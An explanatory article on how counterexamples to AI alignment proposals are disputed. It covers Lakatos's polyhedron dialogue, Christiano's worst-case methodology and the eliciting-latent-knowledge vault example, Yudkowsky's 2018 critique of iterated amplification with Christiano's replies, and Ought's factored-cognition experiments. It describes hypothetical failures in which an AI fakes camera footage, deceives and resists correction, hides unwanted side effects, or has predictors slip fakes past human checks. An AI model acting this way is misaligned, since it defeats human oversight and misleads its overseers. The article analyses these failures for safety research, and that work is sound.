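# Disputed and Retracted Counterexamples to AI Alignment Proposals

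## What counts as a counterexample to an alignment proposal, and how can one be disputed?

AI alignment is research on making AI systems do what their developers intend. An alignment proposal is a method or agent design meant to achieve this, such as a way of training a model or a rule for how a robot should treat its own off switch. Many proposals concern systems more capable than any that exist, so researchers cannot test them by building those systems. Instead, they look for counterexamples, which are cases that satisfy a proposal's assumptions but still end in failure. A counterexample can be a proof, a concrete story or an experiment.

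Counterexamples have considerable influence on which proposals people keep working on, but they are arguments and can be wrong. Proposers and bystanders have contested some and shown that others cover fewer cases than their authors thought. Some of their published replies also turned out to contain mistakes. These disputes are hard to follow, partly because people use the word "break" for at least four claims of very different strength.

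### Four claims that go by the name of a break

The narrowest kind of counterexample is a proof that one design, stated mathematically, leads to a bad outcome. If the proof is sound, it rules out that design, though a design that differs in one clause may be fine.

A proof that every design in a class must fail rules out much more than a proof that one design fails. How much it rules out depends on the conditions that define the class, so people usually get around an impossibility result by dropping one condition and asking whether anyone needed it. People easily misremember one kind of proof as the other, so it is worth checking which kind appears in a 2015 paper on corrigibility (an AI system's disposition not to resist correction, alteration or shutdown).

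A concrete failure story is a sequence of events, each of which looks possible, that starts with the proposal in use and ends badly. Paul Christiano (2021) gives a typical example in *My research methodology*. An AI predicts what its cameras would show after each plan it might carry out, people rate the predicted videos, and the AI picks plans that people would rate highly. If the predictor understands the world better than the raters do, some plans will involve gaining influence in ways no rater can see and using it to fake the camera footage. The fake footage can look better than any real future, so the AI chooses such a plan. Christiano thought this was pretty likely to happen eventually, but far from certain. He also tells failure stories against whole families of methods, including the one that contains his own proposal, iterated amplification, which trains an AI to imitate a group of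 weaker, trusted agents working together and then repeats the step with the result.

The weakest claim is that the proposer has not made the case for the method. The critic points to a missing argument but offers no case of failure. The objection still matters because an unproved safety method, unlike an unproved mathematical conjecture, can do harm if somebody deploys it, so it is reasonable to put the burden of proof on those who would. But the objection leaves open whether the method works, and people who later cite it as a refutation overstate it.

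### Euler's formula and the hollow cube

*Proofs and Refutations (I)* (Lakatos, 1963) is a well-known example from the philosophy of mathematics of how people dispute counterexamples. In it, a teacher and pupils argue over a formula that Leonhard Euler noticed in 1750. The formula is V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces of a polyhedron, a solid with flat faces. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2.

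The teacher offers a proof that goes back to Augustin-Louis Cauchy in 1811. The teacher treats the surface as thin rubber, cuts out one face, and stretches the rest flat on the blackboard. With one face gone, the flat network should give V − E + F = 1. The teacher then draws diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total stays the same. Next, the teacher takes the triangles away one by one. Each step removes either one edge and one face, or two edges, one corner and one face, so the total still doesn't change. The last triangle gives 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

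A pupil then produces a cube with a cubic hole inside it. Inner and outer surfaces together have 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, and 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. (The mathematician Lhuilier found this case in 1812–13 after seeing crystals enclosed in translucent ones in a friend's mineral collection.)

One response, from a pupil called Gamma, is to reject the formula at once, because a single counterexample is enough to refute it.

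Another way to dispute a counterexample is to exclude the object. Delta argues that the hollow cube is not a polyhedron but two polyhedra, one inside the other. The French mathematician de Jonquières made the same argument in 1890. Lakatos calls this move monster-barring, and in his dialogue Delta has to keep revising the definition to sustain it. Delta first redefines a polyhedron as a surface made of polygons. Another pupil then joins two tetrahedra along an edge, which makes one surface and gives 3. Delta adds a clause to exclude the pair, but a solid shaped like a picture frame gives 0, and Delta needs another clause. By this time a pupil has already suggested, sarcastically, that Delta define a polyhedron as anything that satisfies the formula, which would settle the dispute and leave nothing to investigate.

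The remaining response is to restrict the theorem. The hollow cube still counts as a polyhedron, but the formula now covers only polyhedra whose surface can be stretched flat after one face is removed. The proof depends on this step and the hollow cube fails it, which gives a reason for the restriction. Excluding the hollow cube from the polyhedra can lead to nearly the same theorem, but restricting the theorem means admitting that the original claim was too broad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) draws the moral that many "refutations" in mathematics are not really refutations, because something rather like the old thesis often survives.

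Lakatos also distinguishes global counterexamples, which refute the conjecture, from local ones, which refute a step in the proof and may leave the conjecture intact. Removing a triangle from the middle of the cube's flat network removes a face but no edge or corner, so the proof's last step is false, although the cube itself obeys the formula. The teacher patches the proof by removing only triangles on the boundary, but this fails too. If the cube's ten triangles are removed in an unlucky order, the eighth removal takes away two edges and no corner, leaving two disconnected triangles. Similarly, a critic can find a flaw in the argument for an alignment method, and the proposer's fix can have a flaw of its own, without anyone having shown that the method itself fails.

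### How proposers reply

In alignment disputes, these moves appear as a few recurring replies. A proposer may reply that the critic misdescribed the proposal. This can be fair or it can be monster-barring, depending mostly on whether the condition that rules out the critic's case was in the original text or was added after the counterexample appeared.

A second reply is that the counterexample rests on a false assumption. Christiano found this flaw in a counterexample of his own to imitative generalization, a scheme that searches for a model of the world that people can understand and that still predicts the data well. He had imagined an AI that predicts everything by simulating physics at the level of atoms. This is impossible, because the computer running the simulation would have to simulate itself in detail. But an AI that takes some shortcuts, and still thinks in terms lower-level than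 people's or simply alien to them, raises the same difficulty. Showing that an assumption is false therefore rules out only one version of a counterexample, and someone still has to check whether a similar version avoids the flaw.

Proposers can also repair the proposal. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) documents several rounds of repair. The problem is to make a model report facts that shape its predictions but do not appear on camera. In the running example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault, and some of its plans would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The simplest method is to train a "reporter", an extra component that answers questions, on easy cases where people are sure of the answer.

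The counterexample is a reporter that has learned to say whatever a person watching the video would believe. On the easy cases it gives the same answers as an honest reporter, so the training data can't distinguish the two. One repair is to have a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and supply the correct answers. This defeats the bad reporter, but not one that reasons like an extremely thorough human observer. Such a reporter catches every trick a human operator could devise but misses tricks that depend on physics no human knows. The next repair uses AI assistants to extend what people know, and it also has a counterexample. Proposing each repair means accepting that the earlier counterexample works against the earlier method, which people tend to leave out when they say somebody "answered" it.

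Some disputes arise because the two sides use a word in different senses. In Lakatos's dialogue, Gamma uses "polyhedron" to mean a solid and Delta uses it to mean a surface, and the teacher remarks that refutation by counterexample depends on the meaning of the terms. The word "knows" could cause the same problem in the vault example. Christiano and colleagues try to prevent this by requiring the critic to argue that the model understands the question, that its answer is unambiguously wrong, and that it knows the answer is wrong. Borderline cases don't count. A model very likely meets all three conditions if it predicts that a diamond will appear on camera because it is going to put a convincing fake there, and then reports that the diamond is still in the room.

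Another reply is that the proof contains an error. This can be harder to settle than it sounds. According to Lakatos, finding a mistake in an informal proof can take as much insight and luck as finding the proof, and it has sometimes taken decades.

### The worst-case standard

When a counterexample is a failure story rather than a proof, people can disagree about how likely the story has to be. Christiano rules out a training method as soon as he can tell one plausible story in which it costs too much to compete with less careful methods, or in which it leads to what he calls egregious misalignment, where an AI strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. Asked in the comments how compelling a story must be, he replied that he treats a story as basically plausible until proven implausible. He put the chance of finding a method that passes this test at 25 to 50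 per cent.

Christiano and colleagues describe the procedure as a game in which a builder proposes a training strategy and a breaker proposes a test case. The builder says what the model should learn in that case, and the breaker describes something bad that it might learn instead. The builder can then call the scenario implausible, but must support this by pressing for details until an inconsistency appears or by arguing that training would produce the good result after all. The strategy has to handle any test case that is logically consistent and physically possible, however improbable. The breaker may leave the scenario vague, as mathematicians leave proofs informal, provided that someone could make it precise on demand.

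They give a safety reason for being this strict: a method that works on AI of human ability might stop working soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to find another. Strictness is also practical, because inventing one failure is quicker than working out how a system will behave in practice, and toy cases suffice. A commenter on *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* similarly says that the worst case is often far easier to think about than realistic ones. Buck Shlegeris, who wrote that post, warns that people have several distinct reasons for assuming the worst and often conflate them. This matters for interpreting counterexamples, because assuming the worst to make a problem tractable gives no reason to expect the failure.

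An obvious objection is that implausible stories should not count as counterexamples. Real neural networks do not learn tidy simulations of physics, and they do not reason by inference in a Bayes net (a diagram of variables linked by probabilities), as the model in the vault example does. On this view, there is no reason to drop a method because it would fail on a machine that nobody will build.

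Christiano grants the premise that models are messy, but replies that powerful ones will probably still take some steps that resemble deduction or physical simulation. He has seen no alignment method that works because a model is messy, and he doubts that a method that fails on simple reasoning will work just because the model is more complex. Christiano and colleagues add that messiness would, if anything, make it harder to train an honest reporter.

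This is a decent reply, but it covers less than the standard does. *My research methodology* opens by observing that most possible techniques for avoiding egregious misalignment depend on detailed facts about what neural networks learn. A worst-case critic can break nearly all of them by supposing that those facts are different. This shows that the technique relies on a fact, but experiments are needed to tell whether the fact holds. Christiano leaves some room for this, since when he runs out of methods he is willing to add an explicit assumption about the world and discard the failure stories that violate it. Much of the dispute over "unrealistic" counterexamples is about which assumptions a proposer may rely on, and it would go better if both sides named them.

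Deciding whether a failure story counts as a counterexample takes some judgement, however much detail a critic gives. Christiano admits that a computer scientist who says an algorithm is slow on a certain graph can specify the graph completely, but nobody can specify a story about the world that fully. One commenter on his post described a range of standards that a developer might apply. The most lenient developer is content with a story about how the method works. Stricter developers ask whether failure is the most likely outcome, whether any failure is plausible, or whether any failure is possible. The strictest demands a written argument for safety from concrete premises that are each very likely true. Two people can therefore accept every line of a failure story and still disagree about whether it breaks the proposal, because they apply different standards.

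### Contested, narrowed, answered, withdrawn

A counterexample is "contested" if informed people still disagree about how strong it is. It is "narrowed" if it still holds, but for fewer cases than its author first claimed, as when an impossibility proof turns out to need a condition that some designs don't meet.

A counterexample counts as answered if a reply stops it from working against the current version of the proposal and that reply has held up under checking. The reply may expose a fault in the counterexample or change the proposal. The difference matters because a counterexample answered by changing the proposal still works against the old version. A claim attacking or defending a proposal counts as withdrawn if its author has publicly taken it back. Christiano's atom-by-atom story counts as withdrawn, although he replaced it within the same post.

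None of these words means that a proposal works or fails. When a critic withdraws a counterexample, the argument for the proposal's safety is only as strong as it was before. An answered counterexample can also be revived if someone finds an error in the answer, as Gamma did with the teacher's boundary triangles.

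## Did the 2018 critique show that iterated amplification fails in principle?

Christiano proposed iterated amplification as a way to train an AI that is more capable than its trainers. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* (2018) raised a long series of objections to it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, published the critique with Christiano's replies between its paragraphs. Yudkowsky concludes that the scheme is "fundamentally just not a way" to get a powerful aligned AI unless you already have an aligned superintelligence, an AI far smarter than people. If his objections support that conclusion, the scheme fails in principle, and more work on the details won't save it. But they might support only the weaker claim that nobody had shown a complete version that works.

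### How the scheme works

Iterated amplification responds to a trade-off that *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Cotra, 2018) illustrates with a personal assistant. Developers could reward an AI according to how satisfied they are with the eventual results of its actions. The AI might then find strategies that no human would think of, but it would be optimizing a proxy for what the developers want, and even a nearly correct proxy can have a disastrous optimum. They could instead train the AI to imitate a human assistant, which is much less risky but leaves the AI no better than the human. Christiano wanted to start with imitation and still exceed human ability.

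In Cotra's version, a person H first trains a model, A[0], to do the assistant's job as H would. A[0] has no new abilities, but it runs faster than a person, and H can use many copies at once. In the amplification step, H does the job again with the copies' help. One copy finds a time for the weekly meeting, another works out what to order for lunch, another balances the client's budget, and H combines their answers. The team is slow and takes a lot of resources to run, but it should make better decisions than H or A[0] alone.

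In the next step, distillation, the developers train a new model, A[1], to reproduce the team's decisions quickly by itself. H then works with copies of A[1], the developers train A[2] on that stronger team's decisions, and the cycle repeats.

A commenter on Cotra's post worked out how fast the imitated team grows. The calculation assumes that the first model is useless, each team is one human plus two copies of the latest model, and imitation is perfect. If one model imitates *a* humans, the next imitates 1 + 2*a*. Starting from zero, the number of humans goes to 1, 3, 7 and so on, reaching 2ⁿ − 1 after *n* rounds. After ten rounds, a single model would be imitating 1,023 people working together.

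Cotra compares iterated amplification to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program. Its neural network suggests moves, a tree search uses them to look further ahead and choose better ones, and the network then learns to predict the search's choices. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, reported that iterated amplification could efficiently learn complex behaviours in algorithmic environments without an external reward function. So the training loop can work, at least on tasks of that kind, but this result doesn't establish whether it would keep a very capable system safe.

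Cotra says this requires at least three things. Distillation must not introduce harmful aims or lose anything important that H values. Amplification must not introduce harmful aims either, even though the team can do things that no member could do alone. And some people must be able to solve any problem that an arbitrarily intelligent system could solve, given enough time, memory and similarly capable helpers. She thinks these conditions are probably not sufficient. Christiano has described the aim as keeping alignment as an inductive invariant, a property that holds at the start and survives each round.

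Cotra assumes in her explanation that A[0] is already nearly as capable as a human, which caused trouble later. Christiano had in mind a much less capable first model. A commenter reported that Christiano had said he would probably correct this, but that neither published copy had changed.

### Do aligned parts make an aligned whole?

Yudkowsky begins with the amplification step. Christiano had told him that an undistilled team would consist of people who each live for a single day and pass around one another's phone numbers, with none of them seeing the whole picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle in which a person who knows only English follows written rules for manipulating pieces of paper, and the room as a whole answers questions in Chinese. Searle argued that the room doesn't understand Chinese because the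 person doesn't. Yudkowsky thinks the room can understand Chinese, but that the person inside has no way to make it express their own taste in restaurants, because they don't know what it is saying.

The same goes for morality. If good people operate the parts of a computer and nobody knows what it is computing, their goodness does not make the output good. Letting them break the rules whenever they see something wrong does not help, because they can't tell when something is wrong.

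This is a sound counterexample to the claim that any system made of aligned agents is aligned. Christiano replied that his case had never rested on that claim. In his view, a system becomes misaligned because of particular optimization pressures inside it that push towards results nobody wants. He planned to build weak agents without such pressures, combine them in a way that adds capability but not harmful optimization, and repeat.

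The reply is fair, and Yudkowsky had allowed for it. He called the general claim a "straw assertion" and wanted to know which narrower assumption Christiano would put in its place. Christiano supplied one but gave little reason to believe it. When a commenter on LessWrong later accused him of claiming to have removed the pressure towards misalignment, he replied that removing it was a goal and listed several ways it might still arise. People in the team might optimize for things they can't align in order to stay competitive, some ideas might spread through the team because they are good at spreading, and a simulated human might sometimes start scheming. He thought there were plausible ways to deal with all of these but didn't claim to have done so.

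### From arithmetic to Hessian-free optimization

Christiano had challenged Yudkowsky to name a task that such a team could not do. Yudkowsky chose inventing Hessian-free optimization, a method for training neural networks that uses curvature without computing the full matrix of second derivatives. His imagined workers start out knowing only arithmetic. Each can learn algebra by the end of the day, when the developers switch it off.

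Yudkowsky picked the example because he could think of no everyday metaphor for it good enough for engineering. You can explain a second derivative to a beginner as acceleration, but a designer of Hessian-free methods has to understand calculus properly, and no worker lives long enough to learn it. He argued that if the team succeeds anyway, its members must be carrying out a procedure that none of them understands, like an immortal dog trained to operate a computer. The team is then either too weak to be useful or too opaque for its members' good intentions to steer it. In a worse variant he described, the team ends up running a search for whatever its members rate highly. If the search is much smarter than they are, he would expect it to manipulate them.

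Christiano agreed with the critique that aligned agents can carry out unaligned optimization, and that if they do, "we're back to square one". But he did not accept that a team has to be either weak or opaque. He thought people could break hard thinking into pieces that the workers understand. He wanted to find simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky expected different results, then run the experiment.

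Commenters on Yudkowsky's post debated how short each person's working time could be before difficulties began. One thought it plausible that large teams of scientists working for a week each could match any intellectual progress humans can make. But he doubted that ten million scientists working for ten minutes each could match one working for a week, unless they turned into "human transistors". A week is long enough to absorb a summary of what everyone else has found and add to it, but ten minutes isn't. Another commenter worried that on interesting problems, even a week might be spent entirely on catching up.

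Christiano suggested that the workers could divide up the knowledge as well as the work. One could hold constraint A and another constraint B, and the team could still reason about the theory that satisfies both. He conceded that this fails for a skill that a person has learned through long practice, if it exists only in their brain and works only when they face the whole problem at once. The team could not extract such a skill by dividing the work. It would have to learn the skill again from data, and whether it always could depends on how general human reasoning is.

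Neither side had a proof. Yudkowsky says he doesn't see how the workers would do it, and that he isn't sure a system of one-day workers with an IQ of 90 would ever invent fire. His intuition is reasonable, but it doesn't show that there is no good way to divide the task. Christiano expected good demonstrations of divided work within one or two years. Two years later, he said there had been reasonable progress, but it was "much slower than I had hoped".

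The two also disagreed about the comparison with Go. The rules of Go determine who has won, so AlphaGo has an outside check on whether its moves are improving, which iterated amplification lacks. Yudkowsky imagined a network whose Go moves get somewhat better the longer it runs. Developers train a second network to jump straight to the state the first one reaches after 100 steps, run it from there, and repeat the process. If the original network would have stopped improving at some point, the sped-up version stops there too, and nothing in the procedure reveals the problem. Christiano agreed that amplification can do no better than letting a human think for as long as they like, but he didn't think this was much of a limit because he expected people to converge on good enough answers eventually. His position assumes that the last of Cotra's three conditions holds.

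### X-and-only-X

Yudkowsky's most influential worry about distillation is what he calls the "X-and-only-X" problem. X is a property that developers can easily check and train for. They want an output optimized only for X, without some harmful side effect Y hidden in it.

Suppose a team asks for a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. A training score is easy to write, because the team can run the program on thousands of scrambled cubes and count its moves. But the program might also switch the computer's memory on and off in a pattern that transmits mobile-phone signals, and nobody knows how to write a simple score for "solves the cube and does nothing else". A careful team therefore has to solve new problems before training, which a careless team can skip by using the easy score. Yudkowsky guessed that such difficulties could plausibly add two years to a project.

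Exact imitation would avoid the problem, which is what had excited Yudkowsky about Christiano's thinking. An exact copy of a trustworthy person has that person's properties and no others. But an exact copy is very hard to make. Yudkowsky points out that beating the Go master Shusaku would be easier than imitating him so well that a scholar couldn't tell the difference. To copy a human exactly, an AI would need every human ability on top of its own. Yudkowsky sees no way for such an AI to be anything less than a superintelligence, so the developers would need to control a superintelligence before they could take the first step.

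They could settle for an inexact copy, but whether that is acceptable depends on how it differs from the original. If the only difference is that the copy's IQ is five points lower than Christiano's, Yudkowsky is fairly comfortable. If the copy is only good enough that a human can't tell it from the original, it may contain any of the many Ys that a human can't detect.

Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible and that nobody could rely on it. He planned to use informed oversight and reliability instead. In informed oversight, a smarter agent checks the work of a weaker one and has some access to how the weaker one reached its answer, for instance because the two share part of their neural network. The overseer should then be able to tell when an action has been optimized for some hidden Y. Reliability means finding the situations in which an agent is likely to behave very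 badly, proving that there are none, or understanding its internals well enough to see why there are none. An imperfect copy could then make many mistakes without making dangerous ones.

Christiano thought informed oversight and reliability were both hard problems. He wrote that he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed" if Yudkowsky could convince him that either was impossible.

The X-and-only-X objection refutes the argument that iterated amplification is safe because the trained models imitate safe people. Christiano said that this wasn't his argument, but Yudkowsky didn't invent it. In her summary, Cotra hoped that distillation could use narrow, safe training methods that introduce no new behaviour, and imitation was her leading example. Yudkowsky's objection left the proposal depending on two methods that did not yet exist. These methods also depend on amplification, because Christiano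 hoped to get the smarter overseer from the amplified team. If the team can't do hard thinking in small pieces, oversight may fail too.

### A million predictors

The last main objection concerns cost. As Yudkowsky remembered it, Christiano had accepted that the imitating systems might be dangerous and had suggested a safeguard. Developers would train a million different predictors, enough that at least one would have no goal except accurate prediction. They would compare the predictions and, where these differed, ask a real person and discard the predictors that were wrong.

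This multiplies the computation required by a million. Yudkowsky also thought it would need an absurd number of people. Suppose the undistilled team exchanges a quadrillion messages, and a hostile predictor can do damage by tampering with any of a billion of them, or one in a million. To have some chance of inserting a fake, it only has to move about a millionth of its probability away from what a real person would write. So each time the developers consult a real person, the evidence favours an honest predictor by a factor of only about 1.000001. After a million consultations the odds are about 2.7 to 1, and after seven million they are roughly 1,000 to 1. With a million hostile predictors, some could also put more probability on different answers, so that about a thousand of them gained a 1,000-to-1 advantage by chance. Cancelling this takes another seven million consultations. If each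 of the 14 million takes someone a day of thinking, the total is about 38,000 years of work. Yudkowsky suspected that the true figure was 14 million for every bad predictor.

Christiano agreed that a millionfold slowdown would be fatal. He thought even a tenfold slowdown was almost hopeless, whereas Yudkowsky was willing to consider about twentyfold. But Christiano said the large ensemble had always been only one of three possible techniques. He had since become pessimistic about it, partly because a million predictors wouldn't be enough, and now put more hope in verification and in understanding models' internals. His best guess was that clever mathematics could reduce the number of people to a small constant per bad predictor.

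Yudkowsky partly took this objection back in the same document. He wrote that he might see a way to use far fewer samples with generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces fakes and another tries to spot them, but that this would still fail for imperfect imitations. The objection seems right about the method it targets, but Christiano had already abandoned that method.

### Impossible, or only unproven?

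The 2018 critique did not show that iterated amplification fails in principle. That would require showing that no way of combining agents and no way of distilling the result can keep harmful optimization out. Yudkowsky's objections refute a general claim that Christiano didn't rely on and an argument from imitation that he disowned, and they criticize a technique that he had dropped. The Hessian-free example does address the proposal's central claim, but it rests on an intuition about what small workers can achieve together.

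Yudkowsky put his overall complaint more carefully at the start of the text MIRI published. He wrote that Christiano's replies answered each objection locally but seemed to make other difficulties worse, and that he could find no single setting of all the variables at which the whole scheme worked. For example, letting each simulated person think for a month might solve the Hessian-free problem, but then there would be too few examples to train on. A weaker imitator is less dangerous to build, but it may no longer be a faithful copy of somebody trustworthy. I think this is a better argument than the closing verdict, because to meet it the proposer has to describe one version that answers all the objections together. Christiano didn't do that in his replies. He said that nobody was claiming to have finished solving alignment, that the difficulties were all legitimate, and that he largely agreed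 with Yudkowsky's account of them, though not with his account of what Christiano believed.

Yudkowsky warned that he might be criticising his own misunderstanding, and that he couldn't state Christiano's view well enough for Christiano to accept it as his own. A critic in that position can reasonably say that he hasn't seen a working plan, but it is harder for him to show that none is possible. Elsewhere he was less severe than in his summary, writing that he did not think the approach worked "in the present state" and that funders should give Christiano as much money as he could use.

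Rohin Shah, who summarised the exchange in his Alignment Newsletter, also treated the question as open. He was most worried about whether the team could do hard tasks and about inexact imitation. He was optimistic that experiments would settle the first, and he had some hope that informed oversight could address the second if methods for interpreting neural networks turned out to be strong enough.

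Yudkowsky later made an argument that comes closer to showing a failure in principle. He said that if you can inspect each small step of thinking and tell whether the steps will add up to an intelligent, aligned whole, you already know how to build an aligned intelligence and might as well build it directly. He compared amplification to making an aeroplane by working out how to make birds and then joining many of them together. Christiano partly agreed. He accepted that any safe method of amplification could probably also produce a safe AI without the repeated training, and called this "a great reason to think that amplification will be hard". But such an AI would need a huge amount of computing power to run. AlphaGo Zero similarly needs a search procedure that would play perfect Go with unlimited computing power, but repeated training is what makes it practical. So amplification may be about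 as hard as the original problem, but a solution would still be worth having.

### Does alignment survive each round?

Much of the later argument was about induction. Christiano had already made the basic case to Yudkowsky in 2017, saying that before anybody builds an aligned AI with an IQ of 200, they can build one with an IQ of 199. Training improves models gradually, so the gap between the smartest AI people already trust and the one they are training can stay small. Buck Shlegeris, guessing at Yudkowsky's answer, wrote that the learner needed for even the first step would be powerful enough to be dangerous, and that a rival could build the IQ 200 system directly. Christiano replied that the first model would be weaker than a human and similar to the AI of the day, so anyone who thought it couldn't be aligned, or couldn't help with amplification, should be willing to say so and make a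 prediction.

Yudkowsky gave a fuller answer after the 2018 post. He expected a network trained on human judgements to match them on most inputs but to have "weird squiggles" where an unusual input produces something nobody intended. A powerful AI produces unusual inputs all the time, because effective plans are unusual. If a model with these squiggles then helps to train its successor, the developers can no longer treat the training process as neutral. He also doubted that the small steps would work, arguing that a person with an IQ of 100 won't build an aligned person with an IQ of 140, even with a thousand years to work on it.

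Christiano responded that he didn't need a model to match human judgement everywhere, only never to fail so badly that people could not recover. A model can stay well away from catastrophic actions and still do its job. A commenter objected that this may not work for large tasks, such as preventing a nuclear war, because avoiding catastrophe is most of the task and can't be separated from the rest.

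Another commenter found a gap in the induction itself. Each round was supposed to produce a model that performs well on average and never turns to harmful optimization, but the team checking the next model could do well on average and still miss the one flaw that matters. Christiano's answer was to have the team search repeatedly for an input on which the new model behaves badly. If the team misses the flaw in one test out of ten, the other nine still catch it, so good average performance by the checkers gives something close to a guarantee about the model's worst behaviour. This closes the gap if the team is able to find such inputs, which is the reliability problem again. Christiano said that asking for bad inputs directly would not work, and that finding a version of the question that would work was an important research goal.

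On one part of the dispute, Christiano thought there was more than a one-in-three chance that alignment would scale like a good cryptography library, which takes a lot of work to get right and then only needs bigger settings as computers get faster. He believed Yudkowsky was more than 90 per cent confident that it wouldn't. Neither figure implies that iterated amplification is impossible.

### What later clarifications changed

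Some of the confusion came from the proposal's vocabulary. Wei Dai compiled a *List of resolved confusions about IDA* (iterated distillation and amplification), and most of its entries clarify what a word means. For instance, "alignment" had come to mean only that an AI is trying to do what its operators want, which leaves other safety problems to be solved separately.

Summaries of iterated amplification often described distillation as supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples of correct answers. Dai reports that Christiano and others working on the scheme usually had reinforcement learning in mind, in which the model learns to earn a high score. He adds that the score may reward the wrong thing, a further problem that existing accounts of the scheme had neglected. This clarification makes Yudkowsky's X-and-only-X objection more relevant, because he had introduced it as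 a problem with reinforcement learning. A commenter on Cotra's post had asked for separate names for the two versions because he thought the imitation version was safe and the reward version was not.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) still includes an imitation version. It defines "imitative amplification" as repeatedly training a model to imitate a human who can consult that model, and adds that the amplified human oversees the model whenever it changes. Anyone who says whether the 2018 critique refuted iterated amplification therefore has to say which version they mean. One reader who had followed the debate closely wrote under Dai's list that he had gone back and forth on why the scheme was supposed to be safe. He wrote that Yudkowsky seemed to think the answer was imitation, while Christiano's replies pointed to techniques for controlling worst-case behaviour.

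According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, Christiano was optimistic about verification, interpretability and adversarial training (searching for inputs that make a model misbehave and training it on them), while MIRI was pessimistic. MIRI thought his proposals merely hid the core difficulty of alignment, but he was not yet convinced that there was a deep core difficulty. He said he might change his mind depending on whether AIs became deceptive and how they responded to simple oversight.

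Language models have supplied some evidence about imitation. In 2018, Yudkowsky wrote that copying a human well enough to preserve "being smart" and "being a good person", even inside a strange bureaucracy, was "a pretty huge ask". After OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, Christiano argued that this objection looked much weaker than it had. He thought inexact imitations of people would likely do useful work, and mostly share human common sense about what one ought to do, well before they became dangerous. He thought they would probably keep these qualities when many of them worked together, but said this was less clear. A colleague of Yudkowsky's disagreed. He thought a weak model's good behavior was little reason to expect the same from a much stronger successor, and he had seen no good evidence either way on whether many harmless reasoners could do difficult thinking together without the whole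 becoming dangerous.

Christiano makes a reasonable point about how hard it is to make a useful imitation. But his evidence doesn't bear on X-and-only-X, the problem of getting a model to do X without also doing some unwanted Y, because a model with a hidden Y would also have looked fine.

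## What have experiments on dividing up hard thinking shown?

Yudkowsky doubted that people who each spend a day on a fragment of a problem could do hard thinking together, and Christiano wanted to test this by experiment. In factored cognition, as researchers call the idea, someone splits a complex question into sub-questions and other people split those again, until each piece makes sense to a worker who knows nothing about the original question. For example, a person could solve a piece of a hard physics problem without knowing that it had anything to do with physics. If important tasks can't be split like this, iterated amplification will produce weaker AI than rival methods even if it preserves alignment, and developers will have a reason to use something else.

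Little evidence existed when Yudkowsky wrote his critique. Ought (2018), the main organisation testing the idea, reported in July that it had run only informal experiments with one user at a time. A single user remembers the rest of the problem while working on a part, so these trials couldn't show how much harder the work gets when workers are isolated from one another. In its December update, Ought (2018) described two web apps for experiments with people. Mosaic made participants work in a tree of questions and sub-questions, while Relay let them divide up the work however they liked.

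### Ten minutes each

From September to November 2018, 103 volunteer programmers used Relay on problems from Project Euler, a collection of mathematical puzzles that call for some programming. One problem is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. Goldhaber and Evans explain in *Solving Math Problems by Relay* that the first player saw only the problem, spent ten minutes writing notes and code, and passed both to a player who was new to the problem. The chain ended when somebody computed the right answer. The volunteers started 40 problems and solved four.

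The longest chain had 41 players. They made substantial progress, but one line of their code was wrong, and nobody could find it in ten minutes. One participant recalled opening a ten-page document with no clear next step and needing the whole turn to read it. The same participant made the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

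Goldhaber and Evans concluded only that relay with inexperienced players is probably less efficient than working alone. They hadn't compared the two rigorously, and they thought players might get better with practice. Their figures support this caution. They estimated that one player would need 20 to 90 minutes per problem alone. The volunteers spent 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem, so a typical chain had about as much time as one person would have needed. Even a method that only doubled the work would have failed on many of the problems in that time. The 41-player chain is stronger evidence against relay, because it used nearly seven hours.

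Relay was also a loose test of factored cognition, because every player saw the whole problem and had to catch up on everything the others had done, which a worker in a tree of sub-questions doesn't have to do. The result shows that relay did not work as tried, but it is only weak evidence about whether a better division of the work exists.

### Judging film reviews in pieces

Ought later switched from dividing up tasks to dividing up the evaluation of other people's work, which it called factored evaluation. Evans presented the next experiment as a way to learn whether iterated amplification, debate and similar approaches were viable, although it used only human workers and no machine learning.

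In each trial of that experiment, Ought (2020) had an expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and write a claim about it that the expert thought was at least 90 per cent likely to be true or at least 90 per cent likely to be false. The expert then built a small tree of supporting subclaims and quotations, and a second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step. The judges never saw the review. Each was supposed to see a single step, such as one subclaim with its quotations, and estimate how likely it was to hold. If the judges rejected any step, the whole claim counted as false.

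Ought analysed 49 claims, 24 of them true, using 2,722 judgements. Judges who saw only the claim were guessing, and in a forced choice they got 20 of 51 right. With Ought's preferred settings for combining judgements, accuracy was 55 per cent when judges saw only the claim, 65 per cent when they also saw quotations, and 69 per cent when the tree included subclaims. Calling every claim false would have scored 51 per cent. With the largest trees, the method accepted 11 claims, ten of them true, but rejected the other 14 true claims.

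These figures make the method look better than it is, because Ought chose the settings after seeing the data, separately for each size of tree. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, and with other reasonable settings, accuracy for the largest trees fell to 59 or 55 per cent. Ought called the method "brittle in its current form", even for arguments of a few steps, and said its results did not show whether larger trees were better than smaller ones. Its own employees had written the claims, choosing ones that suited small trees.

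Some of the errors came from the splitting itself. One expert supported the false claim that a film featured a group of high-school activists by quoting Ebert calling the characters "kids" and "brats". Anyone who read the review could tell that they were immature people in their twenties, but the evidence was spread over the text, and the second expert had 200 characters to rebut the claim. Ought expected larger trees, and rebuttals in the critic's own words, to help with such cases, but had tried neither, so this experiment too is evidence only about the method as tried. It did show that evidence scattered through a long text may not fit into any small piece of it.

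### Wentworth's argument from ordinary organisations

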